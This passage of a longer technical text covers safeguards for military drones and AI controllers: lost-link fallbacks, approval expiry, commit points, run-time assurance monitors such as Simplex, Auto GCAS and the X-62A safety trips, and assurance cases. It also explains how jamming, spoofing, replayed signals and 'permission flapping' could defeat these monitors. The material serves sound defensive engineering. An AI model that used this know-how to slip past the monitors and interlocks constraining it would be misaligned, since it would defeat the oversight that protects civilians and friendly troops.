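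Handing control back to the operator requires a working link and an operator who is free. Designers can be tempted to use it for every failure they haven't thought about, because it sounds safest. If the operator needs ten seconds to understand the situation, a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 250 metres before anyone is controlling it. The handover therefore needs a time limit and a mode the system switches to if nobody responds.

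Completing the attack is the only fallback that can kill the wrong person while working as intended. It can still be the right choice, for instance when an interceptor is seconds away from an incoming missile. Completing an attack on a vehicle requires a recent approval and good reason to think the target and its surroundings haven't changed.

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) lists "graceful degradation" among the advantages of building military systems around software that can adapt as it runs. The patrol drone's table is a version of this, because it lets a drone with a bad camera still fly home. The paper also mentions adjusting the accepted level of risk during operation. That may suit navigation, where a damaged drone might reasonably take a rougher route. It would be bad for target identification, because a drone with a damaged camera would then be allowed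 to attack on a less certain identification.

### Terminate or ask

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, the directive's one general rule is that it must terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

The 2012 version of this rule mentioned only time. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the addition of geographic and other limits, which closes a gap. Under the old wording, a missile could have followed a lorry into the next valley as long as it stayed within its ten-minute limit.

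Asking for input works well when the drone can still communicate. If the vehicle drives towards the edge of the permitted area, for example, the drone can send a picture and wait for an answer. But if the link has failed, the drone can't send the request, and terminating is the only option left.

Links can also fail in one direction. Suppose the drone's request reaches the operator, who presses "continue", but the reply gets lost. The operator thinks the attack is going ahead, while the drone is still waiting. The reply could also arrive 40 seconds late, after the vehicle has moved. The directive requires the operator's input *before* the weapon continues, so the drone can't treat a missing reply as approval, but it sets no time limit for an answer. The specification should set one and make the drone discard any later reply.

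The rule applies only when a weapon can't stay within its limits, and losing the link doesn't by itself break any limit. If a missile locked on to the approved lorry and then lost contact, the directive would still allow it to hit the lorry at the right time and place. The patrol drone's table is stricter because it treats the lost link as a reason to stop. A force could reasonably choose differently for another weapon.

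The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 text omits this wording, although a drone that starts choosing targets when its link fails would normally need senior review.

The change may make little difference to approvals, since the 2012 version also let officials approve autonomous weapons. But the old sentence was a design rule that engineers could test quickly by switching off the radio, and specifiers can still include it in their requirements.

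### Weapons that gain freedom when the link fails

The war in Ukraine has pushed some designers to build weapons that can continue an attack after losing contact with their operators. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopter drones. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. But each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with its own vision software, and detonate on impact.

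Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, reportedly goes further and can find, select and attack targets without any operator. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that can wait over an area before diving on a target. It can operate where jamming blocks radio control. This description comes largely from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, so it warrants some caution. It also doesn't show how often crews rely on the drone's autonomy.

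Both designs give the weapon more to do when the link fails, but they differ in what a person has already decided. As described, a Spiderweb drone would finish an attack on a group of aircraft that an operator had picked. That would probably have satisfied the old American rule on lost communications, but a V2U that finds its own target would not have.

The target also matters. A bomber parked on a military airfield won't move into a village while the drone is out of contact, and few civilians are likely to be near it, so an approval to attack it can stay sound for quite a while. The same design would be much more dangerous on the patrol drone's road, where farm and military lorries use the same junctions.

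A serious objection to making weapons less autonomous when they lose contact is that if jamming makes every drone harmless, an enemy can protect a whole area with a few transmitters. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli replies that giving a weapon full authority when its evidence is poor doesn't defeat jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission".

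Oktenli would take away only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. A jammed weapon might lose permission to attack but still navigate, preserve a track or relay data. It might keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

This answers part of the objection. The jammed drone stays useful, but the enemy has still stopped the attack, and a force that depends on drones may find that unacceptable. The exception for well-confirmed targets could let some of these attacks continue. A radar that is transmitting, for example, is easier to identify without an operator than a lorry. A force that wants the exception should name the targets in advance and seek approval for the weapon as an autonomous weapon, rather than add the exception without that approval as a "lost-link setting".

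### How long an approval lasts

The operator approves an attack on a lorry, which then disappears behind a wood. Ninety seconds after the approval, the drone sees a similar lorry. The first lorry was moving at 15 metres a second, so it could now be anywhere within 1,350 metres of where the drone last confirmed it, an area of about 5.7 square kilometres. If there is one similar lorry for every five square kilometres, that area will contain, on average, slightly more than one lorry that nobody approved for attack.

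An approval therefore needs an expiry time. Suppose the missile's seeker can examine a circle 300 metres in radius around the expected position, and the missile takes 12 seconds to arrive. The lorry can leave that circle in 20 seconds. The missile has to launch within eight seconds of the last confirmed sighting:

*latest launch = search radius ÷ target speed − flight time = 300 ÷ 15 − 12 = 8 seconds*

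With this limit, an unapproved lorry would be inside the circle only about one time in 18.

As with any target record, the clock starts at the sighting, not when the operator clicks. An operator who studies a frozen image for six seconds has only two seconds left to launch. If the camera keeps the lorry in view without a break, each new image counts as a new sighting and restarts the clock.

The formula gives no limit for a parked launcher, because the target's speed is zero, but people around it can still move. Suppose the operator has checked that nobody is within 200 metres, and the explosion endangers anyone within 50. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second could enter the danger area after 100 seconds, and a car at 15 metres a second could enter it after ten. The missile takes 12 seconds to arrive, so a car could get there first even if the operator launched immediately, and someone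 has to watch the road until the commit point.

Some events should also end an approval early. Oktenli suggests tying an approval to the evidence behind it, so that it lapses if the sensor image, software version, navigation solution or target track changes before the weapon acts. Applied literally, this rule would cancel the approval with every new video frame, so whoever writes the specification has to define which changes count. These should include a break in the track, a switch to a different navigation source, and a bus stopping next to the lorry.

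The clock that times an approval's expiry should run on the drone. If it runs at the ground station, a jammer that blocks the cancellation message also keeps the approval in force. The clock should also be a counter that only runs forward, because many systems set their clocks by satellite signals, and an enemy who can fake those signals to give a false position may also be able to give a false time.

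An approval that expires protects people even when a stop command cannot get through. However, brief interruptions will cause the system to miss some good opportunities, and the operator will have to approve some targets twice.

### Where the commit point falls

The patrol drone's missile flies for 12 seconds and can't turn away during the last four, so the commit point comes eight seconds after launch. The drone stays in contact with the missile and can abort the attack until then.

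However, a lost link takes time to detect. If the drone waits for five seconds of silence, it will detect any failure that begins more than three seconds after launch too late. The table therefore sets the trigger at one second while a missile is in flight, which extends the protection to seven seconds after launch. If harmless gaps of more than a second occur about once a minute, roughly one attack in nine will then abort unnecessarily. That rate seems acceptable when the target is a lorry on a public road, but it might not be for an interceptor.

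Loss of contact, rather than the weapon's ability to turn, may set the commit point. In the European Defence Agency's scenario, the operator's video cut out several hundred metres before her drone reached the troop carrier. Suppose a similar drone flies at 30 metres a second, loses contact 600 metres from its target and continues by itself. It could physically turn away until perhaps three seconds before impact, but its operator can't call it off in the last 20 seconds. A car can drive 300 metres in those 20 seconds.

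A specification should define the commit point as the last moment a command can reach the weapon or the last moment the weapon can obey it, whichever comes first. Low-flying drones often lose their signal behind hills and buildings, so the crew can use a map to estimate when that will happen and look at the target again just before then.

Just Security reports that operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, largely flew it by hand and handed control to the munition only for the final dive, although it could pursue a selected target after losing the data link. A late handover gives the operator more time to notice a mistake, but it also gives the enemy more time to disrupt the attack by jamming. The best point for the handover therefore depends on how crowded the target area is and how good the enemy's jamming is.

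An abort also requires a safe place to send the weapon. Over farmland there will usually be an empty field within reach. If there are houses everywhere within reach, an abort in flight only moves the explosion, so the real commit point is the launch. The drone could stay locked until the operator has marked a safe place to divert to.

### Flying over friendly troops

Earlier in the same European Defence Agency scenario, the operator has to fly her drone over her own troops to reach the front. She must be certain that its autonomous attack mode is off, because the drone can't tell her side's vehicles from the enemy's. Electronic warfare often cuts the connection in this area, and if she lost it while the mode was on, she could not call the drone back.

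The interface's confirmation steps make it unlikely that she'll switch the mode on by accident, but she worries about which mode the drone is in now. The agency warns that people may be unsure which level of autonomy a system is using, or what they are supposed to do as the level changes.

The display should show the mode that the drone itself last reported and the age of that report. When the link fails, the display should change to "unknown". If it keeps showing "manual" because that was true a minute ago, it will reassure the operator when she can no longer know which mode the drone is in.

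A stronger safeguard is to make the autonomous mode unavailable over her own side. The drone could keep the mode locked until it has crossed a line beyond the most forward friendly troops. The line should be at least 1.5 kilometres in front of them if their reported position may be wrong by 500 metres, the drone's own position may be wrong by 400 metres, and the drone could fly 600 metres while searching for a lost target. The mode should also lock again after any restart.

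In the scenario, she considers letting the enemy carriers come closer in the hope of a better signal, but that would bring her drone closer to her own troops. With the lock, waiting too long would leave her with only manual control, and she might lose the chance to stop a carrier that was about to unload infantry. Losing that chance still seems better than an autonomous attack 300 metres from friendly vehicles, since the drone can't tell the two sides apart.

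Troops also move, so the line has to move with them. If the drone hasn't received an updated line for, say, 15 minutes, the autonomous mode should stay locked. The agency calls the general approach "human-before-the-loop", in which people settle the rules of engagement and the order of recovery actions before the drone takes off.

### Getting a lost permission back

Designers tend to give more thought to how a system enters a fallback mode than to how it leaves. Oktenli describes a loitering munition that correctly gives up its permission to attack when its link, navigation and sensors deteriorate. The link then returns briefly. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, the munition regains full permission to attack at the first good reading.

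An enemy can exploit this with a jammer that runs for six seconds in every ten, which would push the patrol drone into Watch and let it out again six times a minute. Oktenli calls this "permission flapping" and notes that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. The enemy could then influence when the weapon is free to attack, perhaps by pausing the jamming just as a decoy drives past.

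Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Engineers use the same idea, called hysteresis, in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so that it doesn't switch constantly around 19. The drone might lose permission as soon as its identification score falls below 0.80, and ask the operator to approve the vehicle again only after the score has stayed at or above 0.90 for ten seconds.

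The patrol drone's table follows this rule by requiring 60 seconds of unbroken signal, but a jammer can then keep the drone in Watch with one six-second burst a minute, a tenth of the effort of continuous jamming. Shortening the wait to 20 seconds would force the enemy to transmit three times as often, which would make the jammer easier to find, but it would also make it easier for the enemy to arrange a deceptive clean interval. Oktenli accepts that no single wait suits every weapon. For example, a ship's guns facing a mass attack need to recover faster than a drone near a village.

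The person who restores a mode also needs evidence that the fault has gone. In the table, the operator may restore the drone after a lost link because the operator can see whether the signal is steady. The operator can't see whether someone has rewritten the software, so the commander makes that decision and has to wait for the technicians. Software, including the separate monitors that enforce limits during operation, can lock the weapons but should not unlock them on its own.

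### When surveillance or planning software fails

A recogniser or planning tool needs a state table too, because people will go on using its output after it has failed. Its designers may see less need for one because the tool can't physically collide with anyone.

The launcher recogniser's makers tested it in daylight. At dusk it should switch to a mode that marks every flag "outside tested conditions" and prevents the flag from becoming a target nomination until an analyst has checked it. Like any caveat, the mark has to stay with the flag. If the image gets worse still, the software should stop flagging and report that it has stopped, because an empty map could otherwise mean either that there are no launchers or that the software is no longer flagging them.

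When the AI fails, analysts go back to watching the video themselves. If a unit has eight video feeds and three analysts, each of whom can watch one feed properly, five feeds will go unwatched. The fallback procedure should list which three feeds take priority, so that nobody has to argue about it during an attack. It should also list the other work that stops, such as the daily summary for headquarters.

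People lose skills they don't use, as the Army found with its Patriot officers. JSP 936 calls it essential that training include difficult cases that "trigger reversionary ways of working", and recommends that projects plan how many staff they'll need. If a unit with three shifts runs one shift a month without the AI, each analyst gets only four practice sessions a year. It would be better to give every shift its own monthly session and to count how many known vehicles the analysts find. If they find half as many as the software does, the commander should know that before relying on the procedure.

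Command-and-control software can deliver outdated orders when a lost connection returns. Suppose a headquarters loses contact with a missile battery for 20 minutes. An officer's order to strike a lorry in a square waits in a queue, and the system delivers it as soon as the connection returns. The order carries a valid credential, but the lorry has left and a market may have opened in the square. Orders need expiry times just as approvals do, and the receiving system has to check them. The planning tool should also show the age of its data during an outage.

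Sometimes the software keeps running but behaves badly. Under JSP 936, if an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, including on ethical grounds, the force must take it out of use until people at the appropriate level have reviewed it. A recogniser that flags ambulances as launchers should therefore be withdrawn even if it meets its overall accuracy target.

The rule is easier to apply if the unit has written down the bounds. For example, the duty officer might have to withdraw the recogniser if it misses more than four of 20 known test vehicles, or flags any vehicle that carries a medical emblem. Without written bounds, an officer can always put off withdrawing it during an operation by waiting for one more example.

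Withdrawing faulty software doesn't remove the outputs it has already produced. If an analyst discovers a fault at 15:00 and the logs show that it began at 12:00, every flag from those three hours is doubtful. At five flags an hour, the unit has only 15 to recheck, but some may already be in target lists, flight plans and a partner's database. The unit has to be able to find them all by software version and time, suspend any attack that depends on them, and tell the partner. Suspending attacks takes priority because an aircraft may already be in the air.

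JSP 936 also requires a force to halt a dangerous system "in a safe manner", which may mean withdrawing it in stages. The unit could immediately stop the recogniser from nominating targets but let it keep sorting video for analysts until the next shift arrives. If the unit has no workable manual procedure, the officer will be under pressure to leave the faulty software running.

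## Enforcing the limits with independent monitors during operation

An officer can withdraw a faulty recogniser only after someone notices the fault, which may take hours. But a drone heading for the edge of its permitted area at 40 metres a second needs a correction within seconds. A run-time monitor can provide one, as part of what engineers call run-time assurance.

The arrangement is meant for a controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network that flies a drone. The network may contain millions of numbers, and its developers can't check how it will respond to every combination of wind, speed and camera image. They can, however, add three simpler parts. A *backup* controller does only one thing, such as stop and hover, which engineers can verify it does reliably. A *monitor* compares the drone's position and speed with its limits many times a second. A *switch* passes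 on the AI's commands until the monitor selects the backup.

If those three parts work, the drone stays within its limits even when the AI gives a bad command. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't have to repeat this verification when someone changes the AI, which saves a lot of work for a team that retrains its network every few weeks.

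### Acting while recovery is still possible

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. It switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one (Crenshaw, 2008). Engineers first wanted it so they could try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them during operation (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

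Sha illustrates the principle of "using simplicity to control complexity" with a sorting program. A fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a simple check confirms that the result is in order. If it isn't, the system sorts the list again with Bubble Sort, a slow method that engineers can prove correct. The final list is correct no matter who wrote the fast program, and would be even if a person did the sorting instead.

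An aircraft's monitor has to act before the aircraft breaks a limit, while the backup still has room to work, because a crash can't be undone. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't brake in time. A check on a sorting program, by contrast, can wait until the program has finished, because a badly sorted list does no harm until someone uses it.

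The monitor therefore has to hand over before the system leaves the set of states from which the backup can keep it safe. As a formula:

*keep the AI in control only while F(x, Δt) ⊆ R; otherwise switch to the backup*

Here *x* is the system's current state, such as its position, speed and heading. *R* is the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. *F(x, Δt)* is the set of states the AI could bring about in the time *Δt* before the monitor can next act, and ⊆ means that all of them are in *R*. Since each check covers the time until the next one, the system is still recoverable when the backup takes over.

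Calculating every possible future state can be slow. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common shortcut is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin and switch when the system leaves the smaller set. The margin depends on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

### A boundary with numbers

Suppose a drone that can hover is flying at 40 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. It takes 0.5 seconds to detect the problem, switch controllers and start braking, then slows by 4 metres per second every second. Its position estimate may be wrong by 30 metres.

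*buffer = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + position error*

*= 40 × 0.5 + 40² ÷ (2 × 4) + 30 = 20 + 200 + 30 = 250 metres*

The drone needs 220 metres to stop, and the position error brings the buffer to 250 metres. The monitor has to hand over control by the time the drone appears to be 250 metres from the edge.

If the permitted area is a square two kilometres on each side, a fixed buffer of 250 metres leaves the AI only 56% of it. The monitor can recover some of this area by recalculating the buffer as the drone's speed changes. At 20 metres a second, the drone needs a buffer of only 90 metres, which leaves 83% of the square.

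The calculation depends on accurate figures. If a heavy load reduces the drone's braking to 3 metres per second squared, stopping takes 287 metres instead of 220. A monitor that still uses 220 metres could let the drone overshoot the edge by as much as 67 metres. The project team should measure the braking with the heaviest load and the strongest tailwind that the specification allows.

A winged drone can't stop in the air, so its backup has to turn. In a 45-degree bank at 40 metres a second, its turning radius is about 163 metres. Adding 20 metres for the delay, 40 for a second spent rolling into the bank and 30 for position error gives a buffer of 253 metres, almost the same as before. But the drone must then keep circling, so the area also needs room for a full circle.

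### The aircraft standard

ASTM, an organisation that publishes technical standards, made this approach a standard for uncrewed aircraft in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017). The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft functions more broadly.

The standard adds an *input manager*, which checks data before the monitor or backup uses it. It also distinguishes the "predefined bound" from the "trigger threshold". For the hovering drone, the bound is the edge of the permitted area, and the threshold is a line 250 metres inside it. Crossing the threshold activates the backup, and if the drone still crosses the bound, the safety system has failed.

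Designers must also work out where the system protects the drone, which it does only where the monitor can detect trouble and a backup can deal with it. Suppose the monitor has a terrain map for 90% of a region, and the backup can handle the winds in 80% of it. These areas overlap in 70% to 80% of the region, and the drone must not rely on the system anywhere else.

ASTM warns designers not to use the method to make up for a poor controller. An AI that triggers its backup every few minutes may never cross a boundary, but it will complete few missions. The standard is also a civil one about keeping aircraft in a safe state, so a weapon could comply with it and still attack the wrong target.

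### The system that pulls fighters away from the ground

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on its F-16 fighters since 2014, in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot instead of an AI, but the logic is the same. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery at that moment, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would come within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

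Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground, little more than three seconds from impact at the rate it had been falling.

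The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent almost three quarters of F-16 deaths. Each credited save depends on a judgment that the pilot wouldn't have recovered in time, which is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious.

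The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

The system's designers ranked "do no harm" first and "do not interfere" second. They put "prevent collisions" last because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably make them do so. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid hitting the ground.

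If a boundary monitor keeps interrupting the AI controller and spoiling missions, the commander may get annoyed, and someone will want to disable the monitor. The unit's authority table therefore needs a row for disabling it.

Auto GCAS's task is also easier than that of most military monitors, because the ground doesn't move and no one is concealing it. Its record is good evidence for monitors that enforce physical limits, but much weaker evidence for those that depend on recognising an enemy.

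### AI pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test AI pilots. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, The Air Current reports. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because things still seem to be going wrong before they improve.

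These trips date from the 1990s, and the school kept them when it installed AI pilots in 2022. The AI then flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. According to the U.S. Air Force, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or almost 5,000 lines per flight. That much new code would be hard to verify between flights by ordinary methods, so the safety of the tests depended largely on the unchanged trips.

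More recently, the AI has started to use the aircraft's own sensors. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the school also tested safety rules that stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users, and installed an AI agent from an outside supplier. A monitor that works with any supplier's AI would help a force that wants to replace one model with another. The intercepts show that the AI could do the task, but a count of how often the safety limits were triggered would better measure how much the AI depended on them.

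An abrupt handover can also ruin a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

*command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)*

The margin *h* measures how close the aircraft would come to a limit if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and *β* sets how quickly the backup gains control as *h* shrinks. If the designers choose *β* so that the backup has half the control when *h* is 100 metres, it has one eighth at 300 metres and full control at zero.

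A human pilot, standing in for an AI, tried to break limits on height, area and g-force. The software completed all 14 test points over five flights. It let the g-force exceed its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the software's simplified model. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against the minimum height. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control. With no failures in 14 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, even if the trials were typical of real flying.

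An uncrewed combat aircraft has no safety pilot on board to take over, and jamming may cut off a safety pilot on the ground, so its backup has to be software that can fly safely by itself. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines a design of this kind, in which a neural network flies an uncrewed wingman in formation while separate software prevents collisions and enforces a boundary.

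The backup may be too complex to verify if it has to keep several fast aircraft apart. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. In simulated groups of F-16s, this method prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Its safety proof depends on the aircraft behaving as the simulation predicts, so the method needs flight tests before anyone relies on it in combat.

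### Limits that software can and can't check

A monitor works well when it can compare a measurement with a number:

| Limit | What the monitor compares | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Position and stopping distance with the boundary | A trustworthy position |
| Altitude | Height with a floor and a ceiling | An altimeter and an accurate terrain map |
| Time | Time since the last sighting with the approval's expiry | A clock that an enemy can't reset |
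| Number of attacks | Weapons released with the number approved | A count that survives a restart |
| Weapon release | The order and aim point with the conditions for firing | A switch that the AI can't bypass |

The last row describes a release interlock, which keeps a weapon locked unless every condition is met. A lift has a similar interlock that stops it from moving while its doors are open. On the patrol drone, the interlock could sit between the flight computer and the missile launcher. It would unlock a missile only if the order carried the operator's credential, the last sighting was less than eight seconds old, and the aim point was inside the permitted area and far enough from the school.

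If the commander forbids strikes within 300 metres of the school, the interlock also needs a margin. It should block any aim point within 340 metres of the school, to allow for 30 metres of position error and a missile that may land 10 metres from its aim point.

Four yes-or-no conditions have only 16 combinations, so engineers can test them all, as well as values just above and below each limit. Only one combination should unlock the missile. Engineers can't use the gradual mixing that worked on the X-62A, because a drone either releases a missile or doesn't. The interlock should stay locked if it loses power or data, although the guns on a ship under missile attack may need a different fallback.

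No such comparison can establish whether a person is a combatant. A man with a rifle beside a lorry may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals. If he is a fighter, he may have just surrendered, in which case the law of war protects him. A camera can measure his height and speed, but his legal status depends on what he has done and what he intends.

Proportionality is just as hard to monitor. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The advantage of destroying a launcher might be great an hour before it fires on a town, and very small after the town has been evacuated. The commander has to weigh the harm against the advantage using information that may not be in any database.

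A second neural network could look for civilians and block an attack if it finds any. This might well prevent deaths, but it would be another system that nobody can fully verify, so it can't be the simple monitor that the safety argument depends on. The force should treat it as an extra warning.

Measurable limits can stand in for part of these judgments. Keeping strikes at least 340 metres from a school protects children there without having to recognise them. But an attack can satisfy every measurable limit and still be unlawful. If the operator's screen shows a green light labelled "all checks passed", a tired officer may take it as legal approval. A label such as "inside area, approval current" would be less misleading.

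### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The launcher recogniser can also fail when it receives an image unlike anything in its training data. An ordinary image classifier assigns every image one of its labels, so it may label a new kind of harvester a launcher with high confidence. Developers can add a detector that scores how unfamiliar each image is and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold.

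The simplest detectors use the recogniser's confidence score, on the theory that it will be lower for objects that weren't in the training images. This fails when the recogniser gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Other detectors measure how far the recogniser's internal representation of an image is from those of the training images, or compare the outputs of several separately trained networks and raise an alert when they differ. The networks may still make the same mistake if they were all trained on the same photographs.

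Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass in a day, and 100 of them are of a kind the recogniser has never seen. The developers set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar vehicles. If it catches 60 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, analysts get 555 alerts, of which only 11% are correct. The other 40 unfamiliar vehicles reach the recogniser without a warning. Raising the threshold might cut the false alerts from 495 to 99, but the detector might then miss 70 unfamiliar vehicles instead of 40.

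The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of unfamiliar image. Detectors generally do well on images that look nothing like the training data and much worse on those that differ only slightly. A detector might miss 5 of 100 images taken in heavy snow, but 60 of 100 showing a familiar lorry with an unusual load. Reporting only the average miss rate of 32.5% would hide the poor performance on the lorries, which is the more dangerous weakness. A project team should therefore ask for the miss rate on each kind of change it expects, measured on examples that the developers didn't use to set the threshold.

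An enemy can defeat the detector by making objects resemble those in the training data. A good inflatable launcher looks like a real one, so the detector is unlikely to raise an alert. An alert is a good reason to send an image to an analyst or lock a weapon, but the absence of one is poor evidence that the recogniser is right.

### When the monitor is wrong

Monitors check so often that even rare errors add up. If a boundary monitor checks ten times a second and one check in a million gives a false alarm, a ten-hour flight includes 360,000 checks and has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. Designers could require three bad readings in a row before the monitor acts. This would prevent most false alarms caused by random glitches, but it adds 0.2 seconds of delay, so an aircraft flying at 40 metres a second would need 8 metres more buffer.

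ASTM recommends writing an acceptable false-alarm rate into the specification. The right rate depends on the harm an unnecessary intervention would do, which is far greater for the air base's interceptors during a raid than for the patrol drone.

A monitor can also miss a real problem because it uses the same faulty sensor as the AI. Suppose the AI heads for the boundary on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor fails on one flight in 1,000 for unrelated reasons. Both happen together on about one flight in a million. Now suppose their shared satellite receiver also gives both a wrong position, which sends the drone over the boundary on one flight in 10,000. The drone will cross the boundary about a hundred times as often as it would without the shared fault.

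A monitor on a separate computer can still fail along with the AI if the two share data or a power supply. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone tests in which the safety software ran independently of the autopilot. That protects the monitor from a crash in the autopilot's software, but both could still receive the same wrong position. The specification should list every sensor, map, clock and power supply that the AI and the monitor share.

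The input manager in the ASTM standard can catch some of these faults by comparing independent measurements. If the satellite receiver shows the aircraft jumping 500 metres in a second while the motion sensors show a steady 40 metres a second, one of them is wrong. Similarly, Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a system it relies on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground.

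Jamming makes a boundary harder to enforce even when the drone detects the jamming immediately. Without satellite signals, the drone estimates its position from its motion sensors. If that estimate drifts by one metre a second, the 250-metre buffer has to grow at the same rate. After 12.5 minutes the buffer reaches 1,000 metres, which is the distance from the middle of the two-kilometre square to its nearest edge. The monitor can then no longer guarantee that a drone flying at full speed will stay inside, wherever it is in the square.

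Spoofing is worse because the drone may not detect it. The patrol drone reacts only when its satellite position differs from the position given by its motion sensors by more than 100 metres. An enemy could shift the false position slowly enough to keep the difference below that threshold. At 40 metres a second, the buffer should therefore allow for at least 100 metres of position error instead of 30, which increases it to at least 320 metres.

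The backup also needs to work without satellites. If the drone holds its hover by satellite position, a spoofer can move it across the boundary while every instrument shows it standing still. A downward-facing camera could hold the drone over a fixed point on the ground, but probably not over water or in fog. In those conditions the drone should leave the area as soon as it detects jamming, while it still has a good estimate of where the boundary is.

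## Testing the system, arguing that it is safe and keeping the argument current

A drone over water or fog should leave its area as soon as it detects jamming, and whoever approves the drone will want evidence that it does so. The project team presents that evidence in an assurance case, where it states one main claim, splits it into smaller claims that together support it, and attaches evidence to each.

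### A case for one claim

The patrol drone, for example, carries two missiles and needs an operator's approval for every attack. The team wants to show that *loss of the link does not lead to an unintended engagement*. The link could fail at any moment, so the smaller claims that support this one have to cover every possible moment of failure.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption most likely to fail |
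|---|---|---|
| The drone notices the loss within 5 seconds, or 1 second with a missile in flight | Radio tests on the ground, and flights in which testers jam the signal | A lost link looks like silence |
| If no missile is in flight, the weapons lock in every mode | Tests of every lost-link entry in the state table | The drone carries the software that the team tested |
| If the loss comes in the first 7 seconds of a missile's flight, the missile turns away into the chosen field | Simulated losses at every tenth of a second, and firings of missiles without warheads | The field is still empty |
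| If the loss comes later, the missile hits the approved target and nobody else | The operator's last look, and measured traffic speeds | Nobody was hidden from the camera |
| The weapons stay locked until the operator approves a target again | Tests with restarts, late replies and recordings of old commands | Nobody else can produce a valid approval |

The claim about late losses is stronger than it looks, even though the missile continues when nobody can stop it. Even with a perfect link, nobody can turn the missile away in its last four seconds. The drone takes one second to notice a loss, so losing the link extends that period to five seconds at most. A car at 15 metres a second covers 75 metres in five seconds, and the explosion endangers anyone within 50 metres. Leaving aside reaction time, the operator therefore has to check that no moving car is within 125 metres of the target, compared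 with 110 metres if the link is reliable.

The most doubtful assumption is probably that the drone will receive no signals once the link is lost. An enemy could record the operator's routine signals and replay them while jamming the real ones. The drone would keep receiving messages with genuine signatures, so its timer would never reach five seconds, and the operator's stop command wouldn't get through. To prevent this, the drone could send the ground station a new random number every half second and treat the link as lost unless a signed reply to a recent number arrives in time. A recording can't contain the right reply, and the check also detects a link that has failed in only one direction.

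The team found this problem by asking how its own claim could be false. A team that only wants its drone approved may not ask that question. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that the aircraft's long record meant it was safe anyway. Someone outside the project should therefore look for flaws in the argument before anyone relies on it.

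### Why learned software breaks the usual method

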